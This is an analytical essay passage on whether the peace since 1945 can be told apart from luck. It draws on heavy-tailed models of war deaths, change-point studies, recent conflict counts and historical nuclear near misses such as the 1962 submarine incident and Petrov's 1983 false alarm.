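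Next, they fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard curve for values above a high threshold, to conflicts with at least 145,000 scaled deaths. The shape parameter was 1.59, with a standard error of 0.13. For recorded deaths, with a threshold of 25,000, it was 1.50. Both are well above 1, which implies an infinite average for the transformed data. Undoing the transformation limits the tail to below 7.2 billion deaths again, which makes the average finite. They call this average the "shadow mean" because it includes wars that the fitted tail implies but that have not yet occurred.

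At the main threshold, the shadow mean is 36.9 million deaths per conflict. The plain average of the recorded conflicts, scaled the same way, is 17.7 million, so the shadow mean is 2.08 times as large. At other thresholds, the ratio ranges from 1.85 to 2.88.

These ratios are less precise than they look. Putting Cirillo and Taleb's printed parameters into their printed formula gives about 31 million, or 1.7 times the plain average, instead of 36.9 million. With everything else fixed, lowering the shape parameter by one standard error gives about 22 million, and raising it by the same amount gives about 42 million. Taleb's later version gives ratios between 3 and 4. In that version, 96 percent of conflicts with more than 10,000 deaths fall below the average, so a person could live through many wars without seeing one as large as the average.

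Large conflicts are also far apart, and the gaps between them vary widely. Cirillo and Taleb measure the variation by the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of a gap from the average gap. These are their results in years, rounded:

| Deaths at least | Average gap, recorded deaths | Mean absolute deviation | Average gap, scaled deaths | Mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 24 | 35 | 10 | 16 |
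| 1 million | 34 | 48 | 13 | 21 |
| 5 million | 93 | 114 | 35 | 47 |
| 10 million | 133 | 137 | 52 | 64 |
| 50 million | 346 | 326 | 104 | 114 |

An 81-year gap is therefore unremarkable for conflicts that kill ten million people, however one measures the deaths. The gaps vary more than they would in a Poisson process, where the mean absolute deviation is about 74 percent of the average gap. A likely reason is that records from the early centuries omit some wars. Cirillo and Taleb tested the Poisson model only on the period after 1500, where the records are better, and could not reject it.

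### Doubts about the data

Estimates of the death toll in the An Lushan rebellion run from 8 to 36 million in Cirillo and Taleb's data, and part of the drop in the Chinese census count may reflect a shortage of tax collectors after the fighting. To test whether such errors matter, Cirillo and Taleb repeated the fit 100,000 times after randomly removing up to a tenth of the large conflicts, and another 100,000 times on resampled data. The shape parameter stayed above 1 in more than 99 percent of the runs. Varying the death tolls within the range of historical estimates also had little effect. These checks are good evidence that scattered mistakes do not create the heavy tail, but weaker evidence against a shared bias, such as ancient chroniclers tending to exaggerate the worst disasters.

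Historians also group fighting into wars in ways that suit a narrative better than a statistical test. The "Mongol invasions" lasted more than a century and, depending on the historian, comprise between 12 and 55 conflicts. Treating them as one war produces one enormous event with long gaps around it. In the later version of his analysis, Taleb splits any conflict longer than 25 years. He reports that splitting the Mongol invasions hardly changes the shape parameter, but the waiting times are less robust. The 2015 analysis gives an average gap of 247 years between conflicts with 20 million recorded deaths. In the later version, all such conflicts fall within the last 150 years and the average gap is under 20 years. The splitting probably accounts for much of the difference.

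Modern records also have gaps. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel note in *After the Hemoclysm* that Correlates of War counts nineteenth-century wars between states only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. As a result, it lists no such wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. Project Mars, a newer database, lists 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, while Correlates of War lists 95 wars between states. Spagat and colleagues also say that Correlates of War overstates battle deaths in the Iran-Iraq War by at least a factor of two, which makes that war the third-largest in the database.

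How a dataset counts deaths can matter even more than which wars it includes. The Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China killed tens of millions of people, but Project Mars records only about 100,000 of them as killed in action, which makes the rebellion a conflict of moderate size by that measure.

### Doubts about the curve

Even with perfect data, more than one curve might fit. The main alternative to the power law is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. It also produces a few very large wars among many small ones, but its tail eventually falls faster than any power law and its average is finite. Martelloni and colleagues fitted both curves to a catalogue of conflicts from 1400 to 2000. The lognormal fit recorded deaths best, while a power law fit best once they divided deaths by world population. For recorded deaths per war, both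 curves accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation, though the power law did so over a narrower range of sizes. In 2009, Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman had also been unable to tell a power law from a lognormal using the wars on record.

The choice of curve matters little for wars of sizes that have occurred several times, because any curve that fits will give similar answers, but it matters much more for wars larger than any on record. A 2018 paper by Clauset extrapolates far beyond the record to estimate the wait for a war with a billion battle deaths, sixty times the toll of the Second World War. Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile* gives his median estimate as 1,339 years, and Bardi's *What are the chances of a war that would exterminate most of humankind?* (2019) gives the 5th and 95th percentiles as 383 and 11,489 years. Both articles take this to mean a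 5 percent chance of such a war within about four centuries, but Clauset's model implies a higher chance. If wars arrive as a Poisson process and the median wait for one this large is 1,339 years, the chance within 383 years is at least 18 percent. The published range probably describes the differences between fitted curves and leaves out the randomness in when such a war would occur.

A curve fitted to smaller wars cannot show whether it extends that far, because that depends on how wars work. Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky argued in 2004 that the largest wars are rarer than a power law predicts, because public pressure to stop grows as more people are drawn in and governments can manage only so many allies and fronts at once. Nuclear weapons weaken this argument, since a few people could order an exchange that killed hundreds of millions before public pressure built up. *Can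 a war cause human extinction* gives a different reason not to read extinction risk off the curve. A war that killed 8 billion people over a hundred years would kill as many people as were alive at its start, but humanity could survive because births would continue.

People who disagree about nearly everything else here agree that the distribution of war sizes has a heavy tail. In his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Steven Pinker made the best-known case that violence has declined. He also wrote there, in a passage that Spagat and colleagues quote, that a war with 100 million deaths was extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely".

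### How wars become large

A war might become large because it starts with intense fighting, lasts a long time, or intensifies. Clauset, Walter, Cederman and Gleditsch (2025) investigated which of these explains the largest wars, using yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 in 299 civil wars and 22 wars that mostly involved two or more states.

How long a war lasts is a poor guide to how many people it kills. A conflict between Ethiopia's government and the Oromo Liberation Front had lasted 25 years by 2008 and killed about 650 people, while the last four years of the Chinese civil war killed more than a million. To measure escalation, the researchers divided each year's deaths by those of the year before. The most common result was no change, partly because the database often spreads a war's total evenly over several years. When the toll did change, it was about as likely to rise as to fall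 by the same proportion. In each further year of fighting, there was about a 10 percent chance that the yearly death toll would double and a 1 percent chance that it would grow at least tenfold.

Because such changes multiply, two tenfold increases add 99,000 deaths a year to a war that kills 1,000 people a year, while two tenfold decreases prevent only 990. Symmetrical ups and downs can therefore produce a very lopsided distribution of final war sizes.

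The researchers then simulated wars with and without escalation. For each simulated civil war, they drew a duration, a first-year death toll and a series of yearly changes from the historical data, with no parameters to adjust. The simulated sizes closely matched the real ones. When they kept the first-year toll constant for the whole war, the simulation produced too few wars of intermediate size. Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year tended to become less deadly, but the researchers found no such tendency in large wars between states. This would explain why very large wars are rarer among civil wars.

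The evidence on wars between states is less direct. The database contained only 97 yearly changes from 18 such wars, too few for a separate model, so the researchers used the changes seen in civil wars and multiplied the starting death tolls by 20. With one change per year, the model produced slightly too few of the very largest wars. With two, it matched the full record from 1823 to 2003. Without escalation, the simulated wars never grew large enough. But the researchers chose these adjustments to suit the record, and they note that other variations fit it too. The study therefore shows only that escalation could have produced Richardson's power law.

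If the chance of further escalation really doesn't fall as a war between states grows, we have less reason to expect a limit on war size just above the largest war so far. But none of the wars in the data was nuclear, and yearly totals are weak evidence about a war that might escalate within hours.

### The size of the tail and the level of risk

The decades since 1945 show how a quiet period can lead people to underestimate the harm of war. The wars between states that began after 1945 give an estimated average of 93,000 battle deaths per war. Clauset's curve gives an average of about 300,000 across wars of all sizes, even assuming that no war can exceed the Second World War. Most of the difference would come from very large wars, which an 81-year sample usually misses. So if the curve is right, most people who estimate the harm of war from their own lifetimes will underestimate it, though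 a few who live through a world war may overestimate it.

A heavy tail alone does not make a catastrophe likely, because the number of large wars also depends on how often wars begin. The exponent sets only how much rarer large wars are than small ones. If the exponent were the same but there were a tenth as many wars, the chance of one as deadly as the Second World War would be about 4.5 percent per century instead of 37 percent. Similarly, a government that avoids all wars in a given decade avoids large ones in that decade, whatever the exponent.

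The tail may also have become shorter. If wars on the scale of the Second World War are now impossible, perhaps because of nuclear deterrence, then 81 years without one were certain. Under Clauset's central estimate, the chance of such a period was 69 percent. The likelihood ratio is about 1.45, so someone who started with even odds between the two possibilities would now assign a 59 percent probability to the shorter tail.

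## Whether the peace since 1945 can be told apart from luck

The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the period since the Second World War "the Long Peace" in a 1986 essay of the same name. In a passage that Spagat and colleagues quote, he acknowledged that those four decades had also seen "a whole series of protracted and devastating limited wars". But he was astonished that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided all-out war despite provocations that he thought would probably have led to one in an earlier era. Steven Pinker took up the idea in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* and added a "New Peace" that began when the Cold War ended.

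Few people in this debate deny that battle deaths have fallen since 1945. Sceptics such as Clauset, Cirillo, Taleb and Braumoeller think the fall may reflect a run of small wars drawn from an unchanged heavy-tailed distribution. If they are right, the outbreaks of the two world wars are as good a guide to the coming century as the decades since 1945.

### Simulated histories without a trend

Clauset tested whether the long peace would be surprising if nothing had changed. Using the same 95 wars, from 1823 to 2003, he counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and ten of those began in 1914 or later. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

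He then generated artificial histories in which the 95 wars kept their real starting years, but each received a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes, with repeats allowed. A minor war of the 1960s could be as deadly as the Second World War. Because every size came from the same list, any trend in these histories was due to chance. Even so, 62 percent of them contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. About 11 percent contained a burst comparable to the era of the world wars, with ten or more large wars in 27 years.

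The 62 percent figure covers quiet stretches anywhere in the 181 years. A different figure applies if there was a reason to single out the years after 1940 in advance. If 24 large wars fall at random across 181 years, the chance that five or fewer land in the last 64 is about 10 percent. Gaddis noticed the peace after it had lasted for decades, which favours the 62 percent figure. But nuclear weapons and the United Nations both arrived in 1945, and either would have been a reason to expect a change then, which favours the 10 percent figure. Both figures are above 5 percent, the usual threshold for rejecting the hypothesis that nothing changed.

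Clauset also asked how long the peace would have to last to pass that threshold. He continued the simulations beyond 2003, with new wars at the historical rate, and extended the real record at its post-1940 pace of one large war every 12.8 years. The real pattern would become significant once 95 percent of the simulated histories had more large wars than the extended record, which took about another hundred years. Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, give his range as 100 to 140 years. With no large wars after 2003, the peace would have passed the threshold only a few decades sooner, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine has since ruled out that scenario.

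Spagat and van Weezel object to treating the 5 percent threshold as the point where evidence against the no-change hypothesis begins to count. They argue that the evidence builds up gradually, so if another hundred peaceful years would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, fifty would already be fairly strong evidence.

### Waiting for another world war

The largest wars provide even less evidence, because they are so rare. Clauset estimates that a war as deadly as the Second World War occurs once every 161 years on average. At that rate, the chance of 81 years without one is about 60 percent. We could reject the rate at the 5 percent level only after about 480 years without such a war (161 × 3.0), or in the 2420s if we count from 1945.

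If the danger of such a war halved in 1945, the chance of 81 years without one rose from 60 percent to 78 percent, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. Even if the danger vanished, the ratio would be only 1.65, so the absence of a third world war can't double the odds that the world became safer.

Counting wars instead of years gives somewhat stronger evidence. Spagat and van Weezel use a list by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch that includes civil wars. It contains 362 wars from the early nineteenth century to 1945, two of which were at least as large as the First World War, so the chance of a war growing that large is about 0.6 percent. The list contains another 212 wars after 1945. At that rate, the chance that none of them would grow that large is 0.994 to the power of 212, or 28 percent. This is lower than 60 percent, partly because the First World War is a lower threshold, but still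 well above 5 percent.

### Searching for the date of a change

Other researchers have looked for a change-point, a date at which the statistical behaviour of wars shifted. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used the same 95 wars as Clauset but modelled wars of every size, not only the large ones. In their model, the chance that a war kills no more than z people is

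F(z) = [x^θ / (1 + x^θ)]^α, where x = (z − 1000)/μ.

The 1,000 is there because the database leaves out smaller wars. The parameter μ sets the scale of a typical war, θ sets how fast the tail falls, and α adjusts the shape of the curve, mostly among the smaller wars. For each possible change-point, the researchers estimated one set of parameters for the wars before it and another for the wars after, then compared how well the resulting models fit the data. The best candidate was 1950, the year the Korean War began. Nygård told Science Norway that the wars after Korea killed a quarter as many people as the wars before it.

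The date of the break is uncertain. Cunen and Hjort (2020), in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, report that 1939 and 1965 are also likely candidates, and Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the break could have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. The difference between 1945 and 1950 matters because the Korean War, one of the deadliest of the past eighty years, counts as part of the peace if the break came in 1945, but as part of the earlier violence if the break came just after the war.

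The same 95 wars can support both Clauset's conclusion and that of Nygård and colleagues because the two analyses used them differently. Clauset looked at how often large wars began. Nygård and colleagues included wars of every size, so a fall in the size of ordinary wars could produce their result. Cunen and Hjort describe the change as a lower median and a lighter tail. But when Spagat and van Weezel fitted power laws separately to the wars before and after the end of 1945, the exponents were almost identical, at 1.54 and 1.55. The evidence for a change is therefore probably stronger for mid-sized wars than for the very large ones that matter most here.

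Cunen and Hjort tried to date the change more precisely by adding evidence from books. They reasoned that if people came to see war as an evil, writers would use words such as "anti-war" more often. In Google's collection of digitised books, the most likely date for such a shift after 1914 was 1962. Combining this with the battle deaths moved the best estimate from 1950 to 1965. This is weak support for the long peace, because the method assumes that both series changed in the same year. Cunen and Hjort also tracked only one word, and they warn that poor data of this kind can contaminate good data.

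Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, estimated how many changes there were, if any, instead of assuming one. Their algorithm splits the record into segments and keeps a break only if it improves the fit by more than a penalty for added complexity. With heavy-tailed data, such algorithms often find breaks that aren't there. On simulated wars with no change, the algorithm found a break about 44 percent of the time with one of the two penalties they used, and usually found three or more with the other. They therefore put most trust in breaks that appeared under both.

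In the Correlates of War data, with civil and colonial wars included, breaks appeared just before the First World War and just after the Second under both penalties. Other versions of the data showed possible breaks in the 1830s, the 1930s and the 1990s. *Pi-Change* (2026) reports breaks in 1913 and 1946, using a newer algorithm of the same name that was given 1914 and 1939 as hints about where to look. This result adds little independent support because it comes from much the same data and the hints pointed to the world wars.

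Two breaks around the world wars, unlike a single break in 1950, mark off about four decades of exceptional violence. The period that followed may have been a return to something like the nineteenth century, which also had long spells without war between great powers. The historian Azar Gat counts two such spells, both of which ended sooner than the present one has lasted.

### Counting conventional wars

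Spagat, Fagan and van Weezel used the 252 conventional wars in Project Mars to test whether wars had become less frequent. From 1800 to 1950, 203 wars began, or 1.34 a year. At that rate, about 82 should have begun from 1951 to 2011, but only 49 did. If wars follow a Poisson process at the old rate, the chance of 49 or fewer is below one in 10,000. For wars above the median size (more than 4,178 soldiers killed in action), about 40 should have begun at their earlier rate, but 28 did. The chance of 28 or fewer is about 3 percent.

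These are strong results for wars in general. Splitting the years before 1951 in two makes the picture less tidy:

| Period | Conventional wars | Wars per year | Wars with over 100,000 killed in action | One such war every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1899 | 150 | 1.5 | 3 | 33 years |
| 1900–1950 | 53 | 1.04 | 7 | 7 years |
| 1951–2011 | 49 | 0.80 | 4 | 15 years |

Wars became rarer around 1900, well before the long peace began. Compared with 1900–1950 alone, the later slowdown is less clear, and the chance of seeing 49 or fewer wars if the rate of war had not changed rises to 7 percent. Whether wars that killed over 100,000 people became rarer depends on the period used for comparison. They came about once every 15 years both from 1800 to 1950 and after 1950, but their rate after 1950 was half that of 1900–1950.

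Spagat and colleagues also calculated the probability of a decline, starting from prior beliefs based on earlier wars. For wars of all sizes, the probability was 91 percent with a prior based on 1800–1950 and 79 percent with one based on 1900–1950. For wars with more than about 30,000 killed, the evidence was ambiguous and, on some measures, slightly against a decline.

Whether the nineteenth century had more wars a year than the period after 1950 depends on the database. In Project Mars, it had nearly twice as many. In the Correlates of War list of wars between states, it had about half as many. Spagat and colleagues blame the list's rule about recognition by Britain or France, which excludes many colonial wars and makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful. The list also begins too late to include Napoleon's wars. Their criticism is a good one if the question is how violent the world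 used to be.

Clauset excluded civil wars because they have different causes and fewer of them grow very large, so including them would make the result harder to interpret. The case for a narrow list is stronger when the concern is nuclear war. A colonial campaign of the 1840s has little in common with a war between two nuclear-armed governments, so a decline in colonial campaigns is poor evidence that war between such governments has become less likely. But a list of only wars between major powers would be too short for almost any test.

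Researchers also dispute what battle deaths measure. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that better military medicine has turned many deaths into injuries, so a modern war looks smaller than an equally violent one in 1850. Spagat and colleagues accept that this happens but count the lives saved as part of the decline. They add that counts of battle deaths leave out soldiers' deaths from disease, which outnumbered deaths at the hands of the enemy in every American war before the Second World War. Including them would make the older wars look worse.

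### What the tests could have detected

A test that finds no change is informative only if it would probably have detected a real one. The chance of detecting a real change of a given size is the test's statistical power. To calculate it, Spagat and colleagues chose an earlier rate of war and a slowdown, then worked out how often 61 years at the slower rate would produce a count low enough to reject the earlier rate. For wars above the median size, the chance of detecting a 30 percent slowdown was below one half. The test would probably miss slowdowns of 10 or 20 percent even with 1.5 wars a year. It would probably detect a slowdown of 40 or 50 percent, even for wars much rarer than those above the median.

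The power is lower for still larger wars. At the rate before 1940, we would expect about 10.4 of Clauset's large wars in 64 years, so only a count of four or fewer would be significant. If the true rate had halved, a count that low would occur about 41 percent of the time, so a researcher would more likely than not find no significant change. For wars on the scale of the Second World War, the power over 81 years is zero, because even a count of zero would have a 60 percent chance if the rate had not changed.

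Failing to detect a change is therefore not evidence that nothing changed, and here the same data favour a change. If large wars arrived at a constant rate, the chance that exactly five of the 24 would fall after 1939 is about 6 percent. If the rate halved after 1939, the chance is about 20 percent. That is a likelihood ratio of 3.3 in favour of a halving, which slightly overstates the support for it because a halving is close to the best fit. Someone who began with even odds would now put about 77 percent on the halving. The evidence points towards a decline but is too weak to rule out luck.

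Clauset agrees that his test cannot rule out a change, because there have been too few large wars to give it much power. But he also concludes that any change cannot have been dramatic, and the counts don't support that much confidence. A 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the rate of large wars after 1939 runs from a fall of about 86 percent, which would surely be dramatic, to a rise of about a third.

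Testing too long a record can also hide a change. Cirillo and Taleb found no departure from a constant process among 565 conflicts over two thousand years. Spagat and van Weezel illustrate the problem with 565 coin flips, in which the chance of heads is 50 percent for the first 500 and 30 percent for the last 65. The expected total is about 270 heads, compared with 282 or 283 for a fair coin, and chance could easily explain a gap of that size. The last 65 flips alone would give about 20 heads instead of 32 or 33, and a fair coin would give so few less than once in five hundred tries.

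Supporters of the long peace can make the opposite mistake. Spagat and van Weezel formally rejected the no-change hypothesis only after dividing deaths by world population, moving the break from 1945 to 1950 and adding civil wars. They give a reason for each step, but trying several reasonable versions of a test makes it more likely that one will give a significant result, and a 5 percent threshold does not allow for that.

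### Dividing deaths by population

In 1950 the world had about 2.5 billion people, so a war that killed 600,000 killed 24 in every 100,000. A war today would have to kill about two million people to match that rate. Whether a study adjusts for population in this way can decide its result.

van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, ran the same analysis both ways on 570 wars from 1816 to 2007. For each possible break, he calculated the share of wars above a given size before and after it, and the probability that the share had fallen. He then averaged the probabilities over sizes from 1,000 to 10 million deaths. With raw deaths, the average never exceeded 37 percent. (The 1,000-death threshold drags it down, because every war on the list passes it, but leaving that threshold out would probably raise the peak only to about 42 percent.) With deaths divided by world population,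 the average stayed above 66 percent for every break from 1940 onwards and was highest for 1947.

In the Project Mars data, the unadjusted evidence for a slowdown also fades once Spagat and colleagues exclude the smaller half of wars. The adjusted evidence remains strong as they raise the minimum war size to the equivalent of several hundred thousand soldiers killed today.

Those who divide war deaths by world population want to know the chance that an average person will die in a war. Spagat and colleagues make the comparison with homicide. India had more than twelve times as many murders as El Salvador in 2018, but its murder rate was less than a sixteenth as high, and a person choosing where to live would care about the rate. Critics reply that each death is a life lost, however many other people are alive. Clauset also objects, on statistical grounds, that dividing by world population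 assumes a war in Yemen would become more violent if Canada's population doubled. Because world population has grown so much, dividing by it will make almost any steady series of wars look like a decline.

Richardson took a position between the two. He expected the number of wars to grow with world population to the power of 0.57, so doubling the population would lead to about 48 percent more wars. The number of wars in his data had instead fallen slightly since 1829, which he thought suggested but did not prove that people had become less warlike.

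Spagat and van Weezel point out that the two results can both be true, since wars may kill as many people as ever while each person's risk falls. Deaths per person are the right measure of harm for a doom argument, which concerns the share of humanity that might die. But the competence version of the argument from survival requires governments to have become more careful, and adjusting for population is misleading there because deaths per person can fall just because the population has grown.

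### The record since 2007

The data behind these studies end between 2003 and 2011. *Pi-Change*, published in 2026, uses wars up to 2007. None of the change-point results therefore cover recent years, which have been violent.

Uppsala University's conflict data programme (*UCDP*) reports eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its records begin in 1946. It counted 65 armed conflicts involving at least one state, also a record, and 13 of these each killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the most since 1992. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people. At least 94,700 of them died in the war between Russia and Ukraine, which accounted for 62 percent of the world's battle deaths. The Oslo peace research institute PRIO also lists fighting between Afghanistan and Pakistan and between Thailand and Cambodia.

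Counts of this kind depend on definitions. In *Reflections on the challenges of systemic disruption*, from the yearbook of the Stockholm institute SIPRI, Haggag (2026) says that conflicts between states doubled from three to six in 2025. He points to the return of large wars between technologically advanced states, including Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the full-scale war with Iran that began in February 2026.

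The new figures are evidence against the view that war between states was disappearing. They are weaker evidence about the largest wars, because the Uppsala count includes conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths in a year. In 2025 alone, deaths in the Ukraine war were more than three times Clauset's threshold for a large war. But at the slower rate of the long peace, we would expect one or two large wars between 2004 and 2026, and at the rate before 1940, nearly four. If Ukraine is the only war between states to have passed the threshold in that time, large wars have been no more frequent since 2004 than they were between 1940 and 2003.

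The claim that has held up best is that no two great powers have fought each other since 1945. World Politics Review made this observation in 2025, adding that the United States and the Soviet Union had come close. The claim depends on judging that China was not yet a great power when its troops fought American troops in Korea from 1950 to 1953. *Is War in Decline?* (2025), a survey of the field in the *Annual Review of Political Science*, concludes that great power wars have declined since 1945 but that war in general has not necessarily declined. It also argues that international norms and laws have changed how governments talk about war more than whether they wage it.

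### From conventional war to nuclear war

Suppose the slowdown in conventional wars in the Project Mars data is real and permanent. These wars now begin about 40 percent less often than they did between 1800 and 1950. The risk of a conventional war turning nuclear would also be about 40 percent lower if every war had the same chance of doing so, but most wars involve no nuclear-armed state, and the wars that could turn nuclear are too few to show a trend. A false alarm could also start a nuclear war in a year with no conventional war.

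The history of the Korean War gives a better reason to connect the two. Spagat and colleagues draw on several historians to explain why 1950 might have been a turning point. Before Korea, many American policymakers thought the United States could win a nuclear war, and little serious thought had gone into deliberately keeping a war limited. The war came close to going nuclear. Each side tried to conquer the other's half of the country, and each attempt ended in disaster. Afterwards, Washington and Moscow competed fiercely but mostly left existing borders alone. If leaders learned restraint this way, the habit would have lowered the risk of both conventional and nuclear war, though later leaders could lose it.

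*Great Power Warfare and the Decline of War Question* (2025) follows wars between the great powers of Western Europe from 1495 to the present and finds that they were becoming less frequent well before 1945. Nuclear weapons cannot explain that earlier decline, so deterrence cannot be the whole reason for peace between France and Germany, and that peace might survive without it. But the finding covers only one region, so it offers little reassurance about the United States and China, or India and Pakistan.

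Even if deterrence caused much of the peace, it may not have reduced the expected harm from war. Suppose nuclear weapons cut the chance of a war between great powers by four-fifths, but such a war would now kill ten times as many people. Expected deaths would then be twice as high as before, even though most generations would see no such war and would reasonably feel safer. The decades without one are evidence only about how likely such a war is, not about how many people it would kill.

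Nuclear weapons have not prevented all fighting between states that own them. India and Pakistan, for example, clashed in May 2025. Haggag warns that precise long-range weapons and new military technology are blurring the line between conventional and nuclear competition. This would make it harder for either side in such a conflict to know when it was about to cross that line.

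## What near misses add to a count of zero

1962 and 1977 count equally in a tally of years without nuclear war. But in October 1962 the United States Navy forced a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo to surface, and nothing comparable happened in 1977. Near misses, which are incidents that could have led to catastrophe but did not, might show how dangerous the years without war were.

The encyclopaedia article *Nuclear close calls* counts any incident that might have led to at least one nuclear explosion. But one explosion isn't a war, and how close an incident came to war depends partly on its type. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) gives examples of three types.

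In a false alarm, a warning system or its operators report an attack that isn't happening. In 1960 a new American radar system reported the rising moon as a Soviet missile launch, with "99.9 percent certainty". Officers at the air defence headquarters, NORAD, dismissed the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

Accidents with weapons are different because the immediate danger is that the bomb itself explodes. In 1961 a bomber lost a wing near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell to the ground. Five of the six safety devices on one of them failed. An explosion would have been a disaster for North Carolina, but it would have led to war only if American leaders had mistaken it for an attack.

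In a political crisis, leaders may decide to use nuclear weapons, or lose control of people who can. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy considered a first strike on the Soviet Union after his military chiefs concluded that conventional weapons could not hold West Berlin. A crisis also makes the other two kinds of incident more dangerous, because people who expect an attack are quicker to believe that one has begun.

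### October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis began when Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing missiles in Cuba. He responded with a naval blockade. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London institute Chatham House, describes two incidents on 27 October 1962 that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had planned.

The first involved B-59, one of four Soviet submarines sent to the area. American ships dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow that it would do this, but Moscow had not told the submarine crews. B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach his superiors and thought war might already have started. By one account he shouted "We're going to blast them now!" before another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to wait for orders. Three senior officers on B-59 had to agree before firing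 the nuclear torpedo, so if this account is right, Arkhipov's refusal was the last safeguard. The other three submarines required only two officers to agree.

Baum and colleagues report a calmer account from the submarine's communications officer, who later said that Arkhipov had helped calm the captain but that the crew never came close to firing the torpedo deliberately. They add that sources conflict on whether the crew could have fired without orders from Moscow. The captain of another of the submarines, B-130, had torpedoes readied mainly because he feared that the political officer would report any reluctance. An order to prepare a torpedo is therefore weak evidence that a captain meant to fire it.

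On the same day, an American U-2 spy plane collecting air samples near the North Pole lost its way and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters chased it for 300 miles before they had to refuel. The Alaskan Air Command sent two fighters to escort it home, and because American forces were on alert, they carried nuclear-tipped missiles. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Lewis and colleagues quote, wrote that the only remaining control on those missiles was the discipline of pilots alone in their cockpits. The U-2 ran out of fuel and glided to safety. Khrushchev later asked Kennedy whether the Soviets could have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

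### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to pass the warning to his superiors at once, because they would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. He told them it was a false alarm. Soviet doctrine led him to expect far more than five missiles in a first strike, and the system had not picked up the missiles' trails. The satellite had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

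If Petrov had reported the warning as real, senior officers and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, would still have had to decide whether to fire, and one of them might also have concluded that the alarm was false. But it took another fifteen to twenty minutes to confirm that Petrov was right, and leaders who wanted to launch before the missiles landed would have had to decide without that confirmation.

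### Multiplying incidents by the chance of escalation

A two-stage model uses near misses to estimate the annual rate of nuclear war. It multiplies the annual rate of incidents by the chance that an incident escalates to war. If there is one incident every four years and one in fifty escalates, the rate is 0.25 × 0.02, or 0.5 percent a year.

Suppose a list has 16 close calls from 1953 to 2022, none of which led to a nuclear detonation. Laplace's rule gives an incident rate of (16 + 1)/(69 + 2), or 24 percent a year, and a chance of escalation of (0 + 1)/(16 + 2), or 5.6 percent. The product is 1.3 percent a year. (Adding one imaginary incident in the second step, instead of two, gives 1.4 percent.)

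This appears to use much more information than a bare count of years, but the near misses almost cancel out. With n incidents in T years, the estimate is

(n + 1)/(T + 2) × 1/(n + 2).

Since (n + 1)/(n + 2) is close to one, the result is close to 1/(T + 2), Laplace's estimate for T years without a war and no information about near misses. A longer list of near misses raises the estimated incident rate and lowers the estimated chance of escalation by almost the same proportion. The list changes the result much only if we have other evidence about how likely incidents are to escalate.

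The table compares the results for three lists with the result of fixing the chance of escalation in advance. Each list ends at about the time it was published. The count for Baum and colleagues leaves out the Second World War, which they include.

| List | Incidents | Years | Laplace's rule in both stages | If 1 in 100 escalates | If 1 in 20 escalates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 close calls, 1953–2022 | 16 | 69 | 1.3% | 0.23% | 1.2% |
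| Lewis and colleagues, from 1962 | 13 | 52 | 1.7% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| Baum and colleagues, from 1945 | 59 | 72 | 1.3% | 0.82% | 4.1% |

When both stages use Laplace's rule, the second list gives a higher figure only because it covers fewer years. If the chance of escalation is fixed instead, the longest list gives a rate more than three times as high as the others.

The survival record is consistent with many near misses or with very dangerous ones, but it is hard to reconcile with both. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren 2013) reports that the physician Alan Phillips listed 20 mishaps, guessed that there had been about 40 in all, and speculated that each had a 1 percent or even a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. At 1 percent each, the world would have a 67 percent chance of getting through 40 independent mishaps without a nuclear war. At 10 percent each, that chance falls to 1.5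 percent.

### What belongs on the list

Chatham House (2022) acknowledges "a great deal of debate" about what counts as a near miss. Lewis and colleagues left out weapons accidents. They also left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 because they thought strategic hedging, not misperception, had driven it. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*, a later list by two of the same researchers (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016), is one case shorter. Bennett's chapter on historical case studies separates twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, or considered or may have considered using them, from thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation.

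Secrecy affects every list of near misses. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Conn (2016) calls her timeline "likely very incomplete" because it relies on declassified American records. Lewis and colleagues found no reported case from China, which could mean that China has had few incidents or has kept them secret.

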